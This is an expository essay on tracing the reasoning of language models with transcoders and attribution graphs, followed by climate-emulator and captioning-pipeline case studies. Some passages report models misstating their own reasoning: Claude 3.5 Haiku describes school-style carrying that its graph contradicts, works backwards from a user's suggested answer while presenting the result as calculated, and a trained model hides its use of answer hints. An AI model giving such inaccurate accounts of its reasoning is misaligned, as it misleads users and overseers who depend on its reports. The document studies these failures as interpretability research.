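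One test in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) checks whether a surrogate ranks the user's question above the background text, and another checks whether its scores match a different language model's ratings of how informative each sentence is. A surrogate could pass both tests by reproducing what people expect a model to rely on, even if the model relies on something else.

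Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is moving away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", jointly pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. That is plausible, but the ablations show only that these words matter together. A direct test would keep the puzzle's logic but replace the trolley and lever with unfamiliar objects. If the model were still wrong as often, familiarity with those words would not explain the error.

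## Whether a replacement model shows the reasoning inside a network

Neither an emulator of the supply model's inputs and outputs nor an ablation surrogate such as COAR could show how the model got from the email about a factory closure to an eight-week delay. The model might have counted the weeks between two dates or just associated the word "closure" with long delays. Finding out requires knowing what the model's parts represent and how each affects the next.

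Replacement models are an attempt to show the reasoning inside a network. Researchers train new units to do the work of some of the network's layers, hoping that people can tell what each unit responds to, and then trace the computation through those units. But the replacement may compute the same output in a different way, in which case the trace would not show how the original network produced it.

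### Training the replacement units

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Two alternating kinds of layer update these lists. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's list separately. An MLP layer is made of simple units called neurons, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

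A transcoder imitates an MLP layer with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace computations in language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied a variant to two models from their employer, Anthropic: a small 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this variant, the cross-layer transcoder, each unit is called a feature. It reads a token's list at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones:

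$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the token's list at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP layer's real output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU keeps a number that is above a threshold and replaces any other with zero. Training chooses the weights $W$ to minimise

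$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The first sum penalises errors. In the second, $\tanh$ rises with a feature's activation and then levels off at 1, so the sum roughly counts the active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. The best transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active, and an error of 11.5%. To label a feature, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what those texts have in common.

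### Drawing a graph for one prompt

An error in one layer changes what the next layer receives, so errors build up through the network. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore record the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's estimate, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, at their values in the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

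That match is not evidence of fidelity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses a similar construction, points out that the match holds only for the given input. Even a terrible transcoder would produce the same match, but with larger error terms.

The construction makes the effect of one feature on another simple to calculate. With the attention patterns and a few rescaling factors frozen, the effect of a source feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is the activation of $s$ times a fixed weight, $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, and the total input to $t$ is the sum of these effects. Suppose the supply model has a feature for long delays. A "closure" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 adds 3 to that feature's input, a date feature adds 0.5, and an error term subtracts 0.4, for a total of 3.1. An attribution graph has an arrow for each such contribution, from the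 tokens of the prompt through the features to the candidates for the next token. Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group related features by hand. In one prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered.

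### How often the graphs are informative

A harder test is to run the replacement without error terms or frozen attention. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded easy cases by testing only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The prompts were specific to that study, so the two figures don't show how much the technique has improved. The paper also concludes from its figure that a poor replacement can't explain why one kind of circuit seemed to be missing from the model. This goes too far, because a replacement can match the original's outputs and still lack a step that the original uses.

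Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles tasks such as arithmetic, rhyme and medical questions. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes. That rate is respectable for a tool that finds mechanisms, but it would be poor for an auditor trying to establish that a model has no hidden mechanism of a particular kind.

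Many of the failures come from the frozen attention patterns. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew on that word. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from a list of possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph didn't show how the model had identified the right option. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists this as a limitation of the method.

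Error terms can also hide everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

### Testing a graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers treat it as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing features in the original and running it to see what happens.

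Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have inferred Texas first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link, replacing the Texas features would not have changed its answer.

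They found evidence of planning in the same way. In about half the poems they examined, features for a possible final word were active before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet. When they injected features for a different word in 25 poems, the line ended with that word in 70% of cases, and it usually led up to the word sensibly.

Ameisen and colleagues also ablated each feature in the original model on 20 prompts and measured how much the features downstream of it changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. In another test, they made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its local replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the effects diverged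 even more in size than in direction.

These interventions are only partly independent of the graph. The method holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer, so intervening on the original model is nearly certain to confirm any direct arrow within that range. The indirect effects are the informative ones, such as whether suppressing Dallas makes "Austin" less likely by weakening Texas.

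The changes also tend to be large. To make Haiku give a synonym instead of an antonym, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the biggest effect. Such tests show that a path can change the answer, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it contributes when the network runs unaltered.

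### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest case of a graph contradicting a model's own account comes from an addition problem. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The graph instead shows several paths running side by side. One handles the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that leads to a feature for sums near 92. The paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Any estimate between 90 and 100 would give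 the same answer.

The step that pairs the endings has a mathematical reason. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature read the two numbers directly, receiving $g(a)$ from the first and $h(b)$ from the second, and was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Since

$$[g(1)+h(4)]+[g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)]+[g(2)+h(4)],$$

at least one total on the right must also pass the threshold. The feature would therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so the network needs something in between, such as a feature for a particular pair of digits.

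Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing the feature for numbers ending in 6. This weakened the whole last-digit path but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Suppressing the feature for 9 gave 91. The intact estimate is better evidence against the school method than the answers are. Under that method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so disrupting the addition of 6 and 9 should also disturb the tens digit. The answers are harder to interpret. For example, 98 has the last digit of 9 + 9, but that sum also carries a 1, so the school method could give 98 too.

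The best test used academic references, where the feature for the endings 6 and 9 was also active even though the text had no plus sign. The journal *Polymer* began around 1960, so adding its volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, and for volume 36 Haiku predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998, which has the last digit the label implied (9 + 9 = 18).

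Haiku's use of parallel paths is therefore well established. The claim that it did no carrying at all is less certain, because the error terms and frozen attention patterns could hide some of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

Arithmetic is also unusually easy to check. The researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They had mislabelled some features when they relied on ordinary text. For instance, they thought the feature for the pair 6 and 9 detected sums ending in 5. No such complete set of cases exists for features that respond to factory closures or harmful requests.

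### A transcoder that memorises what the original computes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built an example in which a transcoder learns the wrong mechanism. Olah, also at Anthropic, calls the note very preliminary, but the example is easy to follow. The original network outputs the absolute value of each input, using two neurons per input:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

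where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this solution almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point $p$, whose first three inputs are 1 and whose other inputs are 0. The transcoder now acquired a feature that detects $p$ and outputs $p$:

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b).$$

The original network does not treat $p$ specially. The transcoder does, because its training penalises active features, and the faithful solution needs three of them to handle $p$ while the memorised solution needs only one.

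With $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the feature's activation at $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, so the output is right. If the first input then falls to 0.9, only the first output of the original network falls to 0.9. In the transcoder, if the memorising feature is the only one active, the first three outputs all fall to 0.9. An analyst who read the transcoder as the real mechanism would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

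Olah's remedy, which follows from this test, was to penalise differences between the Jacobians of the original and the replacement. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that shows how much each output changes with each input. At $p$, the part of the original's table covering the first three inputs and their outputs has ones where each input meets its own output and zeros in the other six places. The memorising feature puts ones in all nine. With the penalty added, the memorising feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly distorted. In real models a perfect match may not be desirable, because neurons that serve several concepts at once blur the slopes.

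Olah also gives a reason to expect that real transcoders can't depart too far from the network's own computation. They have to reproduce the network's state after every layer, not just its final output. Similarly, if two sorting programs must have the same memory contents after every step, they are probably the same program.

Cross-layer transcoders weaken this protection, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a later one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested them on a small network with a known two-step mechanism. The first layer checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true, and does the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer checks whether both conditions hold. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without any active features in the second layer. It had replaced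 the two steps with direct links from the inputs to the answer. Training favours such shortcuts because, once a feature is active, writing to further layers adds little to the penalty.

Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar in a prompt about Copenhagen. Ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over several layers, but the cross-layer version left this out. Because the cross-layer version tends to leave steps out, a step that appears in the graph and passes an intervention, like Texas, is stronger evidence that the network uses that step than a missing one, like carrying, is evidence that it doesn't.

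### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests of a mechanism single out one explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or checking for "$a$ but not $b$" and "$b$ but not $a$" and accepting either.

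The network was small enough to try every possible circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. Of these, 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. Each had an average of 535.8 interpretations of its neurons as logical operations consistent with their activity, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. This is the same kind of test as swapping Texas for California. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different assignments of steps to neurons.

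Some of these explanations may conflict less than the totals suggest. In the supply model's three-part network, parts A and B can each label the closure email "late" on their own, so both count as perfect circuits, but the full explanation is that one part is a spare. Such redundancy could explain many of the 85 circuits, but not how two different algorithms could both pass the intervention test.

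The problem persisted in somewhat larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for language models, since they perform many tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not be representative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

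An engineer who wants to change a model's answer can reasonably accept an explanation that isn't unique, if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. Such an explanation is less satisfying when the question is whether the model's stated reasoning is the reasoning it used, because two explanations can predict the same answers and differ on that question.

### Matching in training and diverging outside it

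Unusual inputs can sometimes distinguish between explanations of a network's reasoning, but simplified models tend to fail on those inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. They then simplified the second attention layer by reducing the vectors it uses to match tokens to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

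A different simplification made each token draw on only one other token. It matched the original model well except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better, so someone who studied only the simplified model would instead have overestimated how well the original handled deeper nesting.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar input doesn't always produce one.

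These simplifications are cruder than transcoders, and the models were very small. But Ameisen and colleagues accept that theirs could have the same problem, since even a transcoder with no error on its training data might behave differently on unusual inputs. They hope to limit the risk by training on varied text and by matching every layer.

### Newer tests of whole replacements

Researchers paid more attention in 2026 to running the replacement as a complete model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a transcoder copies one layer (reconstruction) from how well the assembled model copies the original (replacement). It trains corrections on both, penalising errors in each layer as well as differences in the final predictions. Keeping the penalty on layer errors seems wise, because without it training could make errors in different layers cancel out,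 which would improve the outputs while making the mechanism less like the original's.

The paper also sets a better standard than matching outputs, which is that disturbing the replacement should have the same effect as disturbing the original. According to its subtitle, many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, those features are probably faithful to the network, but they leave it harder to understand than the method's supporters had hoped.

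*DifFRACT* (2026) applied transcoders to the image generator FLUX.1 schnell. The paper shows images for 10 prompts, made with all 32 MLP layers replaced and no error terms. These images kept the overall composition and style of the original model's images, but textures and small objects differed. The paper concludes that its transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits. The images show that errors didn't build up disastrously over 32 layers on those prompts, which is a real achievement. But they can't establish that the replacement composes a picture the same way as the original. To test that, the researchers would have to disturb both models and compare the results.

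### Which claims about reasoning the evidence can support

A model's outputs alone can show that its stated reasoning leaves something out. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small language model to use hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions. The model got 98% of answers right with hints and 38% without, but never mentioned a hint in its written reasoning. The difference between the scores shows that the hints mattered. An emulator fitted to enough such cases could predict how much a new hint would matter, but it could not show how the model used the hint.

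An ablation surrogate can support a claim about what an answer depends on, such as the sentence with the hint or a particular group of attention heads, but it can't establish that those heads compare the hint with the options.

To support a claim about an intermediate step, researchers need both a replacement model and interventions on the original. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to work out the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and told it that a person had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had calculated that value. In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers suggested other answers, Haiku's working led to those instead. Together, these results are strong evidence that Haiku worked backwards on this problem. They don't show how often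 it does so elsewhere, or why it relied on the suggestion, since that depends on attention.

The same approach could test whether the supply model uses dates. A researcher would take two emails about closures of different lengths, find the features that represent the dates in each, and swap them in the original model. If the forecast changed from eight weeks to the length of the other closure, the model would be using the dates in those emails. If it stayed at eight weeks, the researcher might have mislabelled the features, or the forecast might depend on the word "closure" through a path missing from the graph. An email about a cancelled closure would need its own test, because a graph drawn for one prompt may not hold for another.

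## Case reports from climate models and other working systems

Climate scientists have used emulators to investigate faults that nobody planted, whereas in most of the experiments on software and AI agents, researchers had planted the fault and so knew the right answer. A climate model is also a chain of components, with separate programs for the atmosphere, the ocean, and the soil and plants. Specialists usually tune each program separately before joining them, and they may unknowingly set one to compensate for an error in another. McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator*, point out that perhaps no small team knows enough to find a fault that arises where the programs meet. Lawrence describes a similar problem in companies.

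### Too little forest in the Amazon

FAMOUS is a simplified British climate model that runs about ten times faster than its parent model, HadCM3. One of its outputs is the forest fraction, the share of a region's land that trees cover. The real Amazon region has a forest fraction of around 0.6, but FAMOUS with its usual settings simulates only about half that, although it gets other forests roughly right.

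McNeall, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model*, first asked whether better settings would fix this. They had 100 runs that varied seven settings of the land-surface code, such as how much nitrogen leaves contain and how strongly dry soil slows photosynthesis. They fitted Gaussian process emulators to the runs and used them for history matching, which discards settings that are very unlikely to reproduce the observations. Each candidate setting $x$ gets an implausibility score $I$:

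$$I^2(x) = \frac{\big(z - \mathbb{E}[g(x)]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[g(x)] + \mathrm{Var}[\delta] + \mathrm{Var}[\varepsilon]}.$$

Here $z$ is the observed forest fraction, and $\mathbb{E}[g(x)]$ and $\mathrm{Var}[g(x)]$ are the mean and variance of the emulator's prediction. The other two terms are the variances of the climate model's systematic error, $\delta$, and the measurement error, $\varepsilon$. Researchers usually discard a setting with a score above 3, because at least 95% of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of its mean.

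Suppose the observed fraction is 0.60 and the emulator predicts 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the measurement error also has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the model has no systematic error, the score is $0.30/\sqrt{0.05^2+0.05^2} = 4.2$, and scientists rule out the setting. If the emulator's standard deviation were 0.10, the score would be 2.7 and they would keep the setting. A setting can therefore remain just because the emulator's prediction for it is uncertain, which is why scientists call the remaining settings "not ruled out yet".

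At the usual settings, the Amazon scored 3.99, which was enough on its own to rule those settings out. South-East Asia scored 1.24, central Africa 0.56 and North America 0.27. About 12% of 10,000 randomly chosen settings passed the comparison with all four forests, but McNeall and colleagues didn't trust them because they lay near the edges of the tested range, where the emulator was least certain, and were compromises that gave too little forest in the Amazon and too much elsewhere. Settings that suited the Amazon made the other tropical forests too large by about 0.3.

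The 2016 study concluded that the land settings were probably fine and that something else was wrong in the simulated Amazon. The land-surface code might be at fault, since it lacks the deep roots that let real Amazon trees reach water far below the surface. Or the code might be responding correctly to a simulated climate that was too hot and dry. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations because its emulators predicted the forest from the land settings alone.

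### Making the climate an input

The 2020 study separated the possible causes by splitting the model where the two programs meet. Temperature and rainfall are outputs of FAMOUS, but its land-surface code also responds to them, so McNeall and colleagues gave both to the emulator as inputs and called the result an augmented emulator. An analyst could do the same with the buying system by emulating the order as a function of the delivery forecast and then entering the actual delivery time.

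The old runs already varied enough to do this. They used ten versions of the atmosphere and ocean settings, which the 2016 study had ignored, and each run included three tropical forests with the same land settings but different climates. McNeall and colleagues treated each forest in each run as a separate case, which turned 100 rows of data with seven inputs into 300 rows with nine. Rows 1, 101 and 201, for example, come from the same run and differ only in temperature, rainfall and the resulting forest.

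Summarising the atmosphere in two numbers also reduces the number of model runs needed. A common rule of thumb is ten runs per input. Varying the seven land settings and about ten atmosphere and ocean settings would take about 170 runs, while varying the seven land settings and the two summary numbers takes 90.

When the researchers held out runs and predicted them, the augmented emulator had an average error of just under 0.03, compared with 0.058 for ordinary emulators fitted to each forest. Part of that improvement may come from the test itself, because if they held out one row at a time, the other two forests from the same run stayed in the training data. The ordinary emulators didn't have that advantage. But a harsher test, which held out more cases and required more extrapolation, revealed no problem. The emulator's uncertainty estimates matched its actual errors well.

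The researchers then kept the usual land settings, entered the observed temperature and rainfall for each forest, and calculated the differences between the predicted and observed forest fractions.

| Forest | With FAMOUS's own climate | With the observed climate |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −0.28 | −0.08 |
| Central Africa | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| South-East Asia | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Average size of error | 0.14 | 0.09 |

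By this estimate, the faulty climate accounts for 0.20 of the Amazon's shortfall of 0.28, or about 70%. FAMOUS makes the Amazon much too warm and slightly too dry, and both errors reduce the forest. It also makes the other two regions too warm, but the excess rain it produces there roughly compensates.

With the corrected climate, the Amazon results no longer ruled out the usual settings. The implausibility score for the Amazon fell from nearly 7 to 1.3, under deliberately strict assumptions about the other sources of error. Some of that fall came from greater uncertainty rather than a better match. An error of 0.28 with a score of 7 implies a total standard deviation of 0.04, while an error of 0.08 with a score of 1.3 implies about 0.06. If the standard deviation had stayed at 0.04, the new score would have been 2, and the settings would still not have been ruled out.

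The correction also increased the overlap between the settings that suited each of the three forests. Of the settings that suited at least one forest, only 2.6% suited all three before the correction, and 31% did afterwards. But the overlap between South-East Asia and central Africa fell from 74% to 33%.

### How strong the FAMOUS diagnosis is

The result for central Africa is the most awkward. McNeall and colleagues suggest that the emulator may be inaccurate there because the region's real climate lies at the edge of the range the runs covered. They also acknowledge that the land-surface code may lack some process, and that its settings may have been hiding the omission. In that case, the land-surface code would be at fault as well as the simulated climate.

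The emulator also assumes that all three forests respond to climate in the same way. This assumption is safer than it sounds, because the emulator only has to imitate FAMOUS, which has no special deep-rooted trees in the Amazon. But for the same reason, the emulator can't predict what adding deep roots would do. Deep roots might close much of the gap by themselves, as the better climate does. In most of the paper, McNeall and colleagues are careful to say that there is no need to assume a missing process and that they can't rule one out.

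Cause and effect are harder to separate here than in the buying system. Forests return water to the air, so a shrinking forest can make its own climate hotter and drier. McNeall and colleagues used the temperature and rainfall that the runs produced rather than setting them, so the emulator's estimate of the climate's effect on the forest includes some of the forest's effect on the climate.

No one checked the answer by running FAMOUS. None of the 100 runs used the usual settings, so even the original shortfall of 0.28 is a prediction, like the corrected figure of 0.08. One more run, at the usual settings, would have tested the first figure. Testing the second would be harder, because it would mean correcting the atmosphere over the Amazon and letting the forest grow again. The diagnosis is plausible and useful for deciding what to repair, but it rests entirely on predictions of what FAMOUS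 would do.

### An ocean fault that better settings removed

Williamson, Blaker and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and removing structural biases in climate models with history matching*, reached the opposite conclusion about a different fault and checked it against a real run. They studied the climate model HadCM3, in which the current around Antarctica is too strong. Oceanographers considered this a structural error, meaning a fault in the model itself that no choice of settings could fix.

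Researchers varied 27 atmosphere and ocean settings together in the climate model HadCM3. Volunteers ran the model on their home computers, and more than 3,500 runs completed 120 simulated years. History matching against global temperature and rainfall ruled out 56% of the possible combinations of settings. Requiring a realistic Antarctic current ruled out 90.4% of the rest, leaving 4.3% of the original combinations. The standard version of HadCM3 was not among them.

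Some of the completed runs had a realistic Antarctic current, and Williamson and colleagues examined one of them in detail. It also had better winds over the Southern Ocean and more accurate salinity in most of the world's seas. This run is much stronger evidence than a prediction, because HadCM3 itself produced the realistic current. They describe the fault as "not a structural error, but a calibration error".

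The same run made the North Pacific more than 5 degrees too cold, a worse error than the standard version's. Williamson and colleagues define a structural error as a fault that can't be removed by changing the settings without introducing more serious ones. Whether the error in the current qualifies therefore depends on whether the cold Pacific can also be fixed, and on how much a user cares about each. Williamson and colleagues added a requirement for the temperature of part of the North Atlantic, and the emulator predicted that 0.7% of the original settings would meet it along with the others. They had no time or money to run the model with those settings.

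The results also show how a search can lead modellers to blame a component wrongly. Modellers often adjust one or two settings at a time, but the acceptable ocean settings depended on the cloud settings. For some pairs of cloud settings, someone who started from the standard values and changed only one of the pair would never have found an acceptable version of the model, and might have concluded that the model was broken.

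In both cases, some settings passed the first round of history matching. McNeall and colleagues rejected theirs as poor compromises, while Williamson and colleagues took theirs as evidence that the model could perform better. History matching narrows the choices, but people still have to decide which errors they can accept. It also remains generally hard to tell whether an error comes from the settings or from the model itself.

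### Inherited errors and new ones

FAMOUS and HadCM3 are simulators written by people. Newer emulators of the atmosphere are neural networks that learn from a simulator's output and run hundreds of times faster. When such an emulator gets the weather wrong, the error may come from its parent (the simulator or data set it learned from) or from the emulator itself. Zhang (2026), in *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory*, runs the same tests on the emulator, its parent and a record of real weather to find out which. If the parent has the same error, the emulator inherited it.

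Zhang tested three versions of ACE2, an emulator from the Allen Institute for AI. Two were trained on output from SHiELD, an American weather and climate model. The third was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations, which Zhang also used as the record of real weather. From 2001 to 2010, SHiELD had 1.2 to 3.2 times as many hot days on land as ERA5, depending on the threshold for a hot day. An ACE2 emulator trained on SHiELD output from other years reproduced this excess, while one with the same design trained on ERA5 mostly didn't. Because only the training data differed, this is good evidence that the emulator's excess came from SHiELD.

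An emulator used to explain SHiELD should reproduce the excess, even though city planners preparing for heatwaves would want that error corrected. Likewise, an emulator of the buying system should predict 8,200 fans when the system orders 8,200, however foolish the order is. Only errors that the emulator adds can make its explanation of the system wrong.

ACE2 introduced an error of its own by making spells of unusually warm or cool summer weather on land fade too quickly. The correlation between one day's departure from normal temperature and a later day's took 12 days to fall below 0.1 in SHiELD and 11 in ERA5, but no more than eight in the three emulators. Upper-air weather patterns persisted about as long in the emulators as in SHiELD and ERA5, so the problem seems to lie at the land surface.

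This is probably because ACE2 does not track soil moisture. In the real world and in the parents, rain wets the soil, which then evaporates water and cools the air for weeks. Zhang measured this as the correlation between evaporation and rainfall 14 to 30 days earlier. The correlation was weak even in the parents, at 0.043 in ERA5 and 0.078 in SHiELD, but the emulators reproduced only 17% to 23% of it in summer. In the parents, statistically removing the effect of soil moisture eliminated more than 90% of the summer correlation, while removing the effect of land surface temperature left it intact.

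Suppose a scientist asks whether a dry June made a July heatwave worse. SHiELD can represent that link, but ACE2 has almost no way to, so ACE2 would tend to show no effect regardless of what SHiELD would show. This flaw would not be visible in ACE2's count of hot days, which is accurate.

NeuralGCM, another AI model, combines physical equations with learned parts and also has no soil moisture. It kept about 97% of ERA5's summer temperature memory on Zhang's measure, but only 19% of the memory of rainfall. Someone who tested only temperature memory could have wrongly concluded that the model handled the soil correctly.

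Zhang suggests that an emulator will probably need soil moisture to recover the memory of rainfall, but nobody in this study tested this by adding soil moisture to ACE2. The emulators also used a different record of sea temperatures from SHiELD's. That probably doesn't explain the loss in summer, because a conventional climate model given the emulators' record didn't show that loss.

### People standing in for better components

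*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) diagnosed a pipeline of trained models without using an emulator. The pipeline wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it found in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned those words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the picture.

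The designers wanted to know which component to improve, but building a better version of each would have taken months. The researchers instead paid people online to correct each component's output, for example by removing a kite from the detector's list and adding an umbrella. They then ran the remaining components on the corrected output and asked people to rate the new caption. They did this for 1,000 pictures.

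| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The experiment contradicted the designers' assumption that the detector mattered more than the reranker. The full set of corrections cost $1,850 in payments. The experiment ran the system with the corrections in place, so its results are more convincing than a prediction of what a better detector would do.

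Corrections sometimes made a caption worse. In one picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When people removed the computer from the list, the language model assigned such a low probability to a bear in glasses that it described a person instead. Correcting only the detector's list of activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

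Nushi and colleagues emphasise this kind of entanglement, but it seems to have mostly averaged out in their totals. The three separate corrections added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, which sum to 27.5, while correcting everything at once added 29.1. Adding up the separate effects would therefore have nearly worked for a designer planning the next year's work, but not for someone explaining a single bad caption.

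The comparison between components may also favour the reranker. People corrected it by choosing the captions they liked best, and people then judged the results, so the correction was very similar to the final test. A correction to the detector still had to pass through two faulty components. The experiment measures how much a component as good as a person would improve the system, but engineers may get much closer to that standard for one component than for another.

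The method needs components whose outputs people can read and correct, which excludes many parts of a neural network. It also takes new human work for each picture. As future work, Nushi and colleagues proposed training a model on their records to predict which correction would help with a new picture. That model would be an emulator of the kind Lawrence later described, fitted to counterfactuals that had actually been run.

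### What these cases can't settle

The FAMOUS and HadCM3 studies used emulators to diagnose physical simulators, Zhang diagnosed the emulators themselves, and Nushi and colleagues used people instead of emulators. None of these cases used an emulator to diagnose an AI pipeline in everyday use. Together, they show that an emulator can isolate a component, a real run can confirm the emulator's prediction, and correcting a component can reveal where a pipeline loses quality. These are the parts of Lawrence's plan, but no case shows them working together in a company's software.

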